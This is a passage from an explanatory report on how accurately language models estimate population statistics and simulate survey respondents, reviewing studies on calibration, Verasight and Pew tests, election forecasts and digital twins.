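| 5 | 74% | 37% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 22% | 51% |
| 20 | 47% | 13% | 49% |
| 30 | 38% | 9% | 51% |

Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's estimate is worth about five data points, but the table shows how much this varies by subject. On health, o4-mini's estimates were about as accurate as those from a sample of 20 people, but on salaries they were usually less accurate than those from a sample of five jobs. The company results barely change with sample size, possibly because a few huge companies dominate the averages and even a random sample of 30 usually misses them. Measured by average error, most of the models were no better than a sample of five, and some were much worse.

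A rough estimate can still be worth combining with data. With five data points, starting from o4-mini's estimate gave a better result than starting from no assumption on about 70% of targets in all three subjects. With 30 data points, this advantage disappeared for health but grew to 82% of targets for companies.

The models' stated uncertainty was less useful. If it were accurate, a quarter of the true values would fall in the lowest quarter of the model's distribution. For every family of models, more than a quarter did, so the models tended to overestimate. For companies, a range of three standard deviations on either side of even the best models' estimates contained only 80% of the true values, compared with 99.7% in a normal distribution. More confident estimates were more accurate for health, but not reliably so for salaries or companies. Changing the temperature, the standing instructions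 or how the models were asked for the distribution made little difference.

### Stated intervals are too narrow

OpenEstimate tested models from 2025 or earlier. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) put 400 similar questions to eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions covered personality traits by country, health in the US and worldwide, and jobs. The models had to answer each question with an estimate and a 95% interval.

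The larger models were much more accurate. At the highest reasoning setting, the median error was 21% of the true figure for Gemini 3 Pro and 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, but 91% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If the true share is 20%, an error of 23% is 4.6 percentage points.

Refusals and empty answers can make these figures misleading. DeepSeek-Reasoner's median error was 6% at the lowest setting, but it ran out of tokens on most questions and answered only 11%. At the highest setting, it answered every question and its median error was 24%. A fair comparison uses only the questions that all the models answered.

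Depending on the model and setting, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43%. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found the same problem with rough numerical estimates, where 99% intervals contained the true value 65% of the time. They suggest that models behave as if their own distributions had no extreme values.

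The prompt's wording may explain some of the shortfall that Hobor and colleagues found. Their example prompt asks for a "95% confidence interval", so a model could have given the narrow interval a large survey would publish instead of its own, wider uncertainty. Renda and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by asking explicitly for uncertainty about the population figure. Sampling error in the reference figures also causes some misses, since a result near 50% from 500 people has a margin of error of more than 4 points.

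More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but the intervals didn't contain the truth significantly more often. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a related test of the confidence models assign to their answers being correct. That confidence changed too little between easy and hard questions. The figures were also suspiciously round, since multiples of 5% made up 91% of those from models without reasoning and 61% of those from reasoning models. The reasoning models' confidence tracked their accuracy better.

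The checker can correct intervals with conformal prediction, which widens them by an amount learned from questions with known answers. For each of these questions, the checker divides the model's error by the width of its interval. The multiplier for new questions is a high percentile of these ratios, roughly the 95th for a 95% interval.

In the paper by Hobor and colleagues, the multiplier was usually between 2 and 5. Suppose a model answers 12% with an interval of 10% to 14%, which is 4 points wide. With a multiplier of 2, the new interval extends twice that width, or 8 points, on either side of the answer, from 4% to 20%. Under this formula, multipliers of 2 to 5 make the intervals four to ten times as wide, although the paper describes the expansion as two- to fivefold.

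After the adjustment, most sets of intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time. An interval from 4% to 20% may be too wide to use, but it shows the user how rough the estimate is. The paper recommends 15 or more calibration questions, but its formula requires at least 19 for a 95% interval. With 30, the formula uses the largest ratio, so a single bad answer determines the width of every new interval. The correction works only for new questions that resemble the calibration set.

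### Errors in one direction, and the effect of search

Hobor and colleagues also compared the models with a constant guess of 50%. The models were closer on 89% of the personality questions but only 61% of the US health questions. A guess of 50% is easy to improve on when the true share is small, and the models were closer 97.5% of the time for conditions affecting fewer than 20% of people. For conditions affecting more than half, they were closer only 58% of the time.

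The models' health estimates were too low, with a median of 18.0% compared with a median true value of 40.3%. OpenEstimate found that models tended to overestimate, but it tested older models, and many of its targets were averages such as weight or company funding. A correction learned on one kind of question could therefore make estimates for another kind worse.

Giving four of the models web search improved only 40% of the estimates. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but on so few questions that this could be chance. Hobor and colleagues conclude that search interferes with models that already know a subject well. Claude Sonnet's results don't fit that explanation, because its error without search on the full set of questions was about 80%, higher than GPT-5.2's 71% at the same setting.

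Another possible explanation is that the searches found figures for the wrong group or year. The questions asked for subgroup statistics that the researchers had calculated from raw data, so a search would more easily find the national figure or one from another year. Search did worst on US health, where it improved only a quarter of the estimates. The checker can test this explanation by opening the pages the model used and comparing their definitions with those in the question.

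### What has changed with newer models

BehaviorBench tests GPT-4.1, which Plečko and colleagues also tested, alongside models from 2026. The tasks differ, so we can't convert one score into the other, but BehaviorBench shows how much newer models have improved on GPT-4.1. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between each model's stated distribution and the human one, and the last column gives the noise floor from sampling error.

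| What the model estimated | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to personality questions | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Personality scores | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| First moves in economic games (0–100) | 9.7 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Ages | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 0.42 |

The newer models improved most on ages, and Claude Opus 5 halved the error on personality scores. They improved little or not at all on individual questionnaire answers, the task closest to a survey result. But the remaining gap is smallest on that task, where Claude Opus 5's distance is 1.4 times the noise floor.

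The distributions from Huang, Xie and colleagues describe people who took an online personality test or played games on a teaching and research platform. These people weren't a random sample of any country, so a model that matches the distributions won't necessarily give good estimates for US adults. The personality data are also public, so the model may have seen them in training.

### Can a model learn any distribution?

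Altman's claim is about what a learning method can do, while the benchmarks test what particular models have learned. A method that could learn any distribution from enough data could still produce a chatbot that is wrong about marijuana use, because web text doesn't describe people in proportion to their numbers. The results above show that a user can't assume a model already knows the distribution in question, but they don't refute Altman's claim.

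Plečko and colleagues also tried supplying the missing proportions. They drew people from two of the surveys, had a model write 2,500 short life stories for each survey, and trained two small models on the stories, which mentioned drug use or illness as often as it occurred in the data. Training helped on some tasks with one trait and hurt on others. It didn't improve any of the tasks that asked directly about combinations of traits. The experiment was small, but it suggests that training a model on stories about people in the right proportions doesn't automatically teach it those proportions.

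Statistical theory also suggests that combinations of traits will be hard to estimate. Plečko and colleagues cite the statistician Charles Stone's 1982 result that, when little is known in advance about the shape of a relationship, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of traits. Halving the error takes 2^(2+d) times as much data, which is 8 times for one trait and 128 times for five. Real populations are usually more regular than this worst case. If diabetes rises with age in much the same way for men and women, a model doesn't have to learn each combination separately. The benchmark's scores showed no clear decline between two and five traits, although there were few tasks at each number.

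Combinations are difficult even when the model is given the data. In *Beyond Facts*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 YouTube comments about a new film or song and asked what share were positive, or what share were about the acting. GPT-5.1 gave the best estimates on average. All the models were more accurate on overall shares than on shares within a topic, and least accurate on combinations of topic and attitude.

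Some of the models' estimates came close to the true shares even when the models saw only a description of the film or song and no comments. A model may therefore answer well about supplied data while making little use of it. The checker should also ask the same question without the data, and attribute only the improvement in accuracy to the model's reading of the data.

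## Comparing simulated respondents with survey percentages

Simulated respondents answer a survey question one at a time, so the checker can compare their tally with the survey's, first for the whole population (the topline), then for each group within it.

### From descriptions to percentages

The researcher first needs a list of people to describe, with the same mix of ages, places, education and other traits as the population. If a real survey is available, the researcher can copy the traits of the people who took it. Morris and Leff (2026) did this for 2,000 American adults in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, a report for the US survey firm Verasight. One description is of a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida with some college education, a moderate who leans Republican and voted for Donald Trump in 2024. Because the simulated sample contains the same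 kinds of people as the real one, any large difference in the answers comes from the model.

The other way is to draw people from census records, as Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) did in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, also for Verasight. This doesn't require a new survey. But census records don't include party or past vote, so the researchers had to predict these from each person's age, education, location and other traits.

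The model then gets a description of a simulated person, along with the survey's question and answer options. It can pick one answer or give a probability for each, such as 65% approve, 30% disapprove and 5% don't know. Averaging those probabilities over all the simulated people preserves the minority answers, which disappear if the model always picks the most likely answer.

The tally weights each simulated person, as a real survey does. The overall percentage, or topline, can be correct even when the figures for different groups are wrong, because the errors may cancel out. Suppose half the population are Democrats and half are Republicans, and that 5% of the Democrats and 85% of the Republicans approve of the president. The topline is 45%. A model that gives 20% and 70% has the same topline, although it is 15 points off for both parties. With a different mix of people, these errors would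 not fully cancel out. In a state where 60% are Democrats and approval within each party is the same, the true figure would be 37% and the model's would be 40%.

### Early results for and against

Much of the interest in simulated respondents goes back to *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023). They argued that a language model has learned the ways many different groups write and think, rather than a single set of opinions, and that a description of a person can bring out the answers typical of that person's group. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real groups of people.

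They tested it with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by describing thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies from 2012 to 2020 and having the model predict each person's vote. The predictions matched the actual votes 90% of the time, according to the summary in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026).

Votes are an easy test, though, because the descriptions included party and ideology. Assigning every Democrat to the Democratic candidate and every Republican to the Republican one would also be right for most voters. The same Verasight report cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that such techniques work much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others.

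*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2024) challenges the idea that a model's survey answers reflect anyone's opinions. The researchers gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers, and many models favored whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to remove this bias, the answers split almost evenly among the options, whatever the model's size or training data.

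A model can seem to know a group's views only because the group is evenly split. Suppose one group divides 50–50 on a question and another divides 90–10. A model that answers at random will match the first group and miss the second by 40 points, so it will seem to represent the first group better. Comparing the model with a baseline that always guesses an even split will show that it does no better than the baseline for either group.

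In that paper's main tests, models answered the questions without being given a description of a respondent, so the results don't show that descriptions are useless. The results do mean that a checker should shuffle the answer options for simulated respondents too, and confirm that the answers change when the description does.

### Verasight's tests of toplines

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published the longest series of tests comparing simulated respondents with its own surveys. It has a commercial interest in simulated respondents doing badly, but its reports give the wording of many prompts and questions, so others can repeat much of the work.

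The first test, in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris 2025), compared several models with a real survey. The average topline error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model, and the average error for demographic groups was 8 points. Morris and colleagues later gave more detail on GPT-4o-mini, which answered as 1,500 survey respondents. It was about 4 points off on approval of Trump, but about 15 points off on average for Black and for Hispanic respondents. A sample of 1,500 US adults contains roughly 180 Black people. Chance alone would typically cause an error of 3 or 4 points for a group that size, so most of the 15 points came from the model.

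The model did worse on a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes can be built. It put the wrong side in the lead and almost never answered "don't know".

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* tried to improve the simulated answers by adding each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs to the description, asking the model to reason before answering, and switching to GPT-5. The changes helped most on voting intentions for Congress, but the same configuration made the estimate of Trump's approval worse, and answers on immigration remained far off in every version.

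Pollsters and market researchers supplied the questions for Morris and Leff's test, which made it harder for Verasight to choose ones that suited its case. The survey had 52 single-answer questions on politics, health care, education, technology, society and daily life. GPT-5.2's average error across their 305 answer options was 14.5 points.

The mean absolute error of 14.5 points understates the problem, because this measure falls when questions have many options, and these had about six each. Multiplying 14.5 by 305 options, dividing by 52 questions and halving the result gives an average total variation distance of 42.5 points. This means that, on average, more than four in ten simulated respondents would have to change their answer to a question to match the survey.

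The average error was 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 points on health care. The best and worst questions were:

| Question | Average error |
|---|---|
| Whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable | 2.5 points |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 points |
| Interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 points |
| Whether workers who know AI are less likely to lose their jobs | 29 points |
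| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 points |
| Whether employers respect online degrees as much as others | 33 points |

Opinions on the first three divide by party, and the descriptions included party and 2024 vote. The descriptions gave no indication of whether someone had received bad medical care.

The model's percentages were also too low for popular answers and too high for rare ones. When Morris and Leff plotted the model's percentages against the survey's, the slope of the line was 0.82, where 1 would be ideal. The average option in this survey drew 17% of answers, so an option that 67% of people chose would be at about 58% on that line.

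The researchers left questions that allowed several answers out of these averages because the model did so badly on them. It never selected 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people chose, and it tended to select only one or two obvious answers. A total of 0% for an option that a researcher expected some people to choose is therefore a warning sign, even before it is compared with a survey.

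### The strongest Verasight version

For the June 2026 report, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best simulated poll they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records and added facts about each person's local area. Then they used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 received these profiles and gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 political questions.

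The average topline error was 6.6 points. The table shows some of the results. Its last column, calculated from the average error and the number of options, shows how many simulated respondents would have had to switch answers to match the survey.

| Question | Options | Average error | Would have to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |
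| Likelihood of considering a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 points | 25% |
| Priorities for the federal budget | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high incomes | 6 | 6.1 points | 18% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Whether the Iran operation is a good use of tax money | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| Approval of Trump | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
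| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |

On the last two questions, the simulated poll was nearly as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people.

On average across the 16 questions, 14% of the simulated respondents would have had to switch answers to match the survey, compared with 43% in the January test. The two tests used different questions, and all the June questions were political, so the new method accounts for only part of the improvement.

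The June test also made the task easier for the model in two ways. The researchers weighted the simulated people to match the party and past vote of the interviewees whose answers served as the reference. In a real application, an error in the assumed share of Democrats would affect the overall results. The prompt also specified how common "don't know" answers should be, giving a range of 18% to 35% for questions on topics such as statehood for Washington, DC, and the details of the budget. Without that guidance, the errors might have been larger.

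Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, as one would expect when nearly all the error is bias.

Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points to the predicted attitudes and the other 3.0 to the language model. But subtracting average errors doesn't separate the two sources, because an error in a person's assigned party can offset an error in the model's answer or add to it. A direct test would be to run the model twice, once with real respondents' own attitudes and once with predicted ones, and compare the results.

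### Errors by party

The errors were larger within each party than for the population as a whole:

| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 points |
| Independents | 10.4 points |
| Republicans | 11.7 points |
| Democrats | 13.8 points |

Errors were larger for the simulated party groups than for racial and age groups, where they were mostly in the high single digits. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were both less partisan than real ones. In an ordinary poll, by contrast, estimates for a party are usually more precise than those for a racial minority, because more respondents belong to the party.

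The way the researchers assigned attitudes may be partly to blame. They predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, using each person's demographic traits and location. If the predictions didn't take one another into account, the simulated Democrats would include too many people who voted for Trump or call themselves conservative, which would move the group's answers toward the middle. The example profile in the report is an independent who is "very liberal" and did not vote, a combination that exists but may be too common in the simulated sample.

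This would also explain a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. The model did not pull Black voters, young people or college graduates toward an even split in the same way, although these groups also lean heavily Democratic. Race, age and education came directly from census records, so the researchers didn't have to predict them.

### Pew's test

Pew Research Center published its own test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), on September 30, 2026. The simulated respondents were digital twins, each built from detailed data on one real person. The researchers concluded that surveys of simulated respondents estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

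*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes two other faults in its chapter on toplines. The simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, and they made some answers look nearly universal. A model that gives the most likely answer for almost every description would have the second fault.

Pew and Verasight both found subgroup results unreliable, but the errors went in opposite directions. Verasight's simulated Democrats and Republicans were too alike, while Pew's simulated demographic groups were too different. The two tests built their respondents differently, and a later section examines why some methods shrink differences between groups and others exaggerate them. Without testing a particular method, a checker can't safely assume that the real gap between two groups is larger or smaller than the simulated one.

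Pew also has a stake in how well simulated respondents perform, since their failure would support its decision not to use them. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion, and that its US polls rely on a panel of roughly 10,000 randomly selected adults. Still, a randomly recruited panel is a stronger reference than an opt-in poll.

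### A test against the 2026 Senate elections

Most of these tests compare a model with surveys whose results, or earlier versions of them, may have been in its training data. Verasight avoided this problem for the 2026 midterm elections by finalizing its forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the vote.

The researchers built a table of 21 million combinations of traits, with an estimate of how many people have each one. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew's national figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 simulated people for each state. GPT-6 Sol gave each person's probability of voting for each candidate. The comparison was with polling averages from the same day:

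| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE on the two-party margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

An error in the margin is twice the error in either candidate's share of the two-party vote. If a candidate wins 52% to 48% and the forecast was 50–50, the share is off by 2 points and the margin by 4. The simulated respondents' 8.3-point error in the margin therefore corresponds to an error of about 4.2 points in each candidate's share.

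Much of the gap between the two methods comes from their lean toward Republicans. Without each method's average lean, the errors would be about 6.0 points for the simulated respondents (the square root of 8.3² − 5.7²) and 5.1 for the polls. The forecasters could not have made that correction in advance, because they didn't know the lean until the votes were counted. But the corrected errors suggest that the simulated respondents captured the differences between states almost as well as the polls did.

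Both methods may have leaned Republican partly because opinion moved toward the Democrats in the last five weeks. Starting from the 2024 results could have added to the simulated respondents' lean if the people who turned out in 2026 were more Democratic than those who voted for president in 2024.

Fourteen races are a small sample, and the methods differ by only one winner, which could easily be luck. Errors in different states also tend to go in the same direction, so the races count for less than 14 independent tests. The returns were preliminary, as of November 5. The result is therefore modest evidence that polls did better, and it does not support the idea that simulated respondents can replace them. Each state's 2024 presidential margin would be another useful comparison, because the simulated electorates already contained that information.

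Verasight also compared simulated groups of voters with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated differences between groups had a correlation of 0.79 with the real ones, so they mostly went in the right direction. But they were too small, which correlation doesn't measure. If every simulated gap were half the real one, the correlation would still be 1. The largest errors were for young people, independents who lean toward neither party and people who had not voted in 2024.

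An election tests only one kind of question, and a person's party strongly predicts their vote. The researchers also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that had not yet published its results. Those questions may be a fairer test of how the method handles opinions.

### Tests outside the United States

One of the more favorable results comes from Chile, where researchers compared models from OpenAI, Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen) with a random-sample survey of public opinion. They tested 128 combinations of prompt, model and question, with 1,482 simulated people in each. On questions about trust, accuracy for individuals was above 90%. The F1 score, which combines the share of the model's yes answers that were right with the share of real yes answers that it predicted, was also above 90%.

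A model can score high on these measures and still get the percentage wrong. Suppose 90% of people distrust an institution and the model answers "distrust" for everyone. Its accuracy is 90% and its F1 score for that answer is 95%, but its estimate of the share who distrust the institution is 100%, which is 10 points too high. Its answers would also show no differences between groups. The checker can compare the model's score with the score from giving everyone the most common answer to see whether the model does any better.

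*Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a dissertation from the London School of Economics, compared 600 real people in the United States and Egypt with simulated ones. For each country, the simulations used three models (GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4) and three levels of detail in the prompt, producing 18 datasets in total. The models reproduced the overall pattern of approval, but results for single questions were mixed, and the match was considerably worse for Egypt. The choice of model made a notable difference, but the amount of detail in the prompt made little.

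The training data for these models probably contained far more about Americans than about Egyptians, and the models in *NaijaFacts* likewise got more American statistics right than Nigerian ones. A good result in the United States is therefore weak evidence that simulated respondents will match surveys in a country with less published text and fewer polls. Their answers have to be checked against a local survey, which may be hard to find where simulated respondents would save the most money.

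### Favorable results

Companies that sell simulated respondents make the strongest claims for accuracy. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* reports an average error of 3.3 points against figures from Pew, Gallup, the Census Bureau, the Federal Reserve and others. The company says it builds each digital twin from the observed behavior of a real person. StatSocial puts the typical error at 1 to 3 points for randomly recruited panels and 5 to 6 points for opt-in panels, which would place its product between the two.

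Published survey percentages from organizations like these are likely to be in a language model's training data, so a small error may be partly due to memorization. Verasight's simulated respondents also came within about 2 points on the two most heavily polled questions but missed others by 10 or more. To support a general claim of accuracy, a vendor would need to test unpublished questions chosen by someone else and report the error for each one.

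CMOtech Asia, a trade publication, describes a paper that compared a synthetic audience with several human samples. According to the article, Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology, considered the study one of the first convincing large tests to show that simulated respondents can replace real ones. The paper also found that the choice of online panel can change a survey's conclusions. But if the human panels disagree with one another, coming close to their results is an easier test than coming close to the truth. A random-sample survey or an official statistic would show which panel was right.

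In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. Models tend to choose the middle of a five-point scale, so the researchers had the models describe in words how likely they were to buy the product. Software then compared the meaning of each reply with sample statements for the five points and turned the similarities into a rating.

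The method reached 90% of the consistency that people show when they rate the same products twice, which makes it promising for ranking product ideas. It is less promising for estimating percentages. The researchers report a similarity above 0.85 between the simulated and human distributions, measured as 1 minus the largest gap between their running totals. A similarity of 0.85 would allow a 15-point gap in, for example, the share of people who rate a product 3 or lower. The surveys also covered only one type of product. Morris and Leff report that an earlier Verasight test on brands and products, which used a different method, did much worse than the company's tests on politics.

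### When the errors are small

Morris and Leff suggest that simulated respondents are accurate only if the model has learned how different groups feel about the subject and people's answers can be predicted from the traits in their descriptions. Presidential approval meets both conditions. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in presidential approval and voting intentions for Congress.

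The second condition seems to matter more than whether the subject is new. The questions about Venezuela and Iran both concerned recent military action and explained what had happened, but the error was 12.8 points for Venezuela and 4.6 for Iran. The Iran question asked for an opinion that largely follows party, while the Venezuela question asked how much people had heard, which party doesn't predict well. The rule has limits, since the model missed by 9.2 points on the question about deporting all undocumented immigrants, which is both familiar and partisan.

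Where these conditions hold, a much simpler method may work just as well. If party, ideology and past vote determine nearly all the answers, a statistical model fitted to an earlier poll can use those traits to predict them too. Pollsters also publish new figures on presidential approval every week. Simulated respondents would be most valuable for questions that nobody has asked, but tests so far show some of their largest errors on those questions.

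In the June test, having the model reason step by step about each person before answering reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Moon and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the range of answers, but they counted single answers, whereas Verasight's model gave probabilities after reasoning, which could still reflect uncertainty. Replacing GPT-5.4 with a smaller version, or combining GPT with Claude, made almost no difference overall.

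Verasight also had the model research each question and estimate the national percentages, then shifted every simulated person's probabilities to move the topline halfway to that estimate. This helped on difficult questions, especially those about recent events. But the adjusted topline combines simulated responses with a direct estimate, so a checker should also test the estimate alone. If the estimate alone is just as accurate, the simulated people do not make the topline more accurate.

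Giving the simulated people current news made most answers worse. The model used the national picture in the news briefing as an instruction for how each person should answer, and people with very different descriptions began to give similar answers.

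## Comparing simulated individuals and the links between their answers

Survey data also show how answers are related, such as whether people who distrust the police also distrust the courts. Simulated respondents can match the percentage of people who gave each answer and still get these links wrong.

Suppose 1,000 people say whether they trust the police and whether they trust the courts, and half of them say yes to each question. Both simulations in this table match those percentages exactly:

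| | Survey | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the police | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trust the courts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trust both | 400 people | 250 | 500 |
| Trust only the police | 100 | 250 | 0 |
| Trust only the courts | 100 | 250 | 0 |
| Trust neither | 400 | 250 | 500 |
| Correlation | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Here a correlation of 0 means that one answer gives no information about the other, and 1 means that the two always agree. In the survey, 80% of people who trust the police also trust the courts. The figure is 50% in simulation A and 100% in simulation B, although both simulations match the survey's toplines.

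A model can produce Simulation A when it answers each question separately, using a short description of the person, because only that description links the answers. It can produce Simulation B when it infers one general attitude from the description, such as a tendency to trust, and applies it to every question.

The same problem appears in medical data. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three models summary statistics for 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures and had each model write a table of 1,000 invented patients. Gemini 3.8 Flash's averages typically differed from the real ones by only 0.001 standard deviations. But its correlations between variables, which the researchers had not supplied, were off by 0.105 on average and by up to 0.262. Each model produced only one table, which is too few to tell which model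 is best.

Four further checks test whether simulated data are fit for analysis, and each supports a different use:

| Check | What to compare | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Person by person | Each simulated answer with the real person's answer | Predicting or ranking individuals |
| Correlations | The links between pairs of answers | Describing which answers go together |
| Regression | Coefficients, and predictions for real people | Estimating how one trait relates to an outcome when others are held constant |
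| Treatment effects | The difference between groups in an experiment | Estimating what a message or policy would change |

### Agreement person by person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, created a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 studies on the participants and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Some of the studies were new, so their results could not have been in the training data.

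The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between person and twin by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average gap of one point gives 75%. The twins scored 74.8%, compared with 62.9% for random answers. People who answered the same questions twice scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers, although these were not the questions used to score the twins. The twins were therefore about 63% of the way from random answers to human consistency. Simulated people built from only 14 demographic facts did about as well as the twins.

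The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.197. A twin that gives typical answers can be close to the real person on most questions, but correlation measures whether people with higher scores also have twins with higher scores. On one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, adding the detailed answers to the demographic facts raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

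A correlation of 0.2 is too weak for decisions about individuals. If the scores are normally distributed, a person whose twin is in the top half has about a 56% chance of being in the top half too, compared with 50% by guessing.

The twins' correlation is still better than it looks, because a standard method needs many real answers to match it. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a common machine-learning method, on the same detailed data plus some people's real answers to each new question. It needed about 180 of those answers to match the twins, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650. The twins could therefore save a lot of interviewing when the goal is to rank people on a new question, although the original 500 questions took each person an average of 145 minutes. They were much less useful for estimating averages. They missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations,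 about as accurate as a random sample of eight people.

The twins' correlations were especially low on political outcomes, such as whether the government should regulate pricing, so good results on presidential approval or voting don't generalize to all political questions. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly, which makes them unsuitable for measuring what people know.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a stricter measure, the share of answers that matched exactly. Their data came from a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. The models received five demographic facts about each person and that person's answers to 28 questions, and had to predict the answers to 14 others. The results were:

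| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression using demographics | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |

The random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, learned from other respondents' answers to the same 14 questions. The language models had no such examples, and Ku and colleagues emphasize that the best one still reached about 90% of the forest's accuracy. That figure overstates how close the model came, because predicting the most common answer for everyone is already 46.6% accurate. The prompts included the population's percentages for each question, so the models could have applied this rule. Qwen3.5 beat the rule by 5.5 points and the forest beat it by 11.7, so the model's gain was a little under half of the forest's.

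The gap between the models and the forest depended on the topic. The three models averaged 67.2% accuracy and the forest 66.3% on which party would best improve welfare. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, the models averaged 23.3% and the forest 56.1%. Safety training could have made the models avoid taking a position on this sensitive question, but it doesn't explain the gap, because removing it raised Gemma's accuracy from 12.0% to 18.5% and lowered gpt-oss's from 28.2% to 18.6%.

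The models' answers had 67% to 85% of the real standard deviation, and the forest's had 72%. Any method that always gives its single best guess loses variation, whether or not it is a language model. An analyst using a forest can avoid this by drawing answers at random according to the forest's estimated probabilities.

### Correlations between answers

A simulation can predict individuals poorly and still reproduce the links between answers, since those links belong to the population. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, argue for judging simulated data by such population-level patterns. Their benchmark, SSDataBench, tests five kinds:

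| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Distribution of one variable | How many people have each level of education |
| Link between two variables | Education and income |
| Prediction from several variables | Income from education, age and sex |
| Sequence of life events | Finishing school, marrying, having a child |
| Link between sequences and traits | Whether that order differs by education |

Xie and colleagues compared 15 models with seven surveys, including the US General Social Survey and Understanding Society, which follows British households over time. The models tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simplified types. A model could therefore reproduce the most common path but miss people who marry before finishing school or return to education at 40. The models received little information about each person, so digital twins might do better. Preliminary results suggest that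 training on data from the relevant field helps.

A smaller study tested the links within a psychological questionnaire. For *Plausible but Not Valid*, 37 models answered 68 questions about work and organizational change as 100 Lithuanian employees, using up to 11 facts about each. The researchers compared the answers with those of all 263 employees in the original survey. Besides percentages and correlations, their overall score covers the consistency of answers, an indirect effect and differences between groups:

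| Source of the answers | Overall | Percentages | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.886 | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Statistical model fitted to the other 163 people | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| MiniMax M3, the best language model | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 0.444 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

The last row shows the same pattern as simulation A, but in real data. Its percentages are nearly perfect and its correlations are almost entirely missing. The human score of 0.886 is a better target than the earlier 0.825, which came from only 53 people. The 0.886 is slightly inflated, though, because the 100 people it is based on are among the 263 they are compared with.

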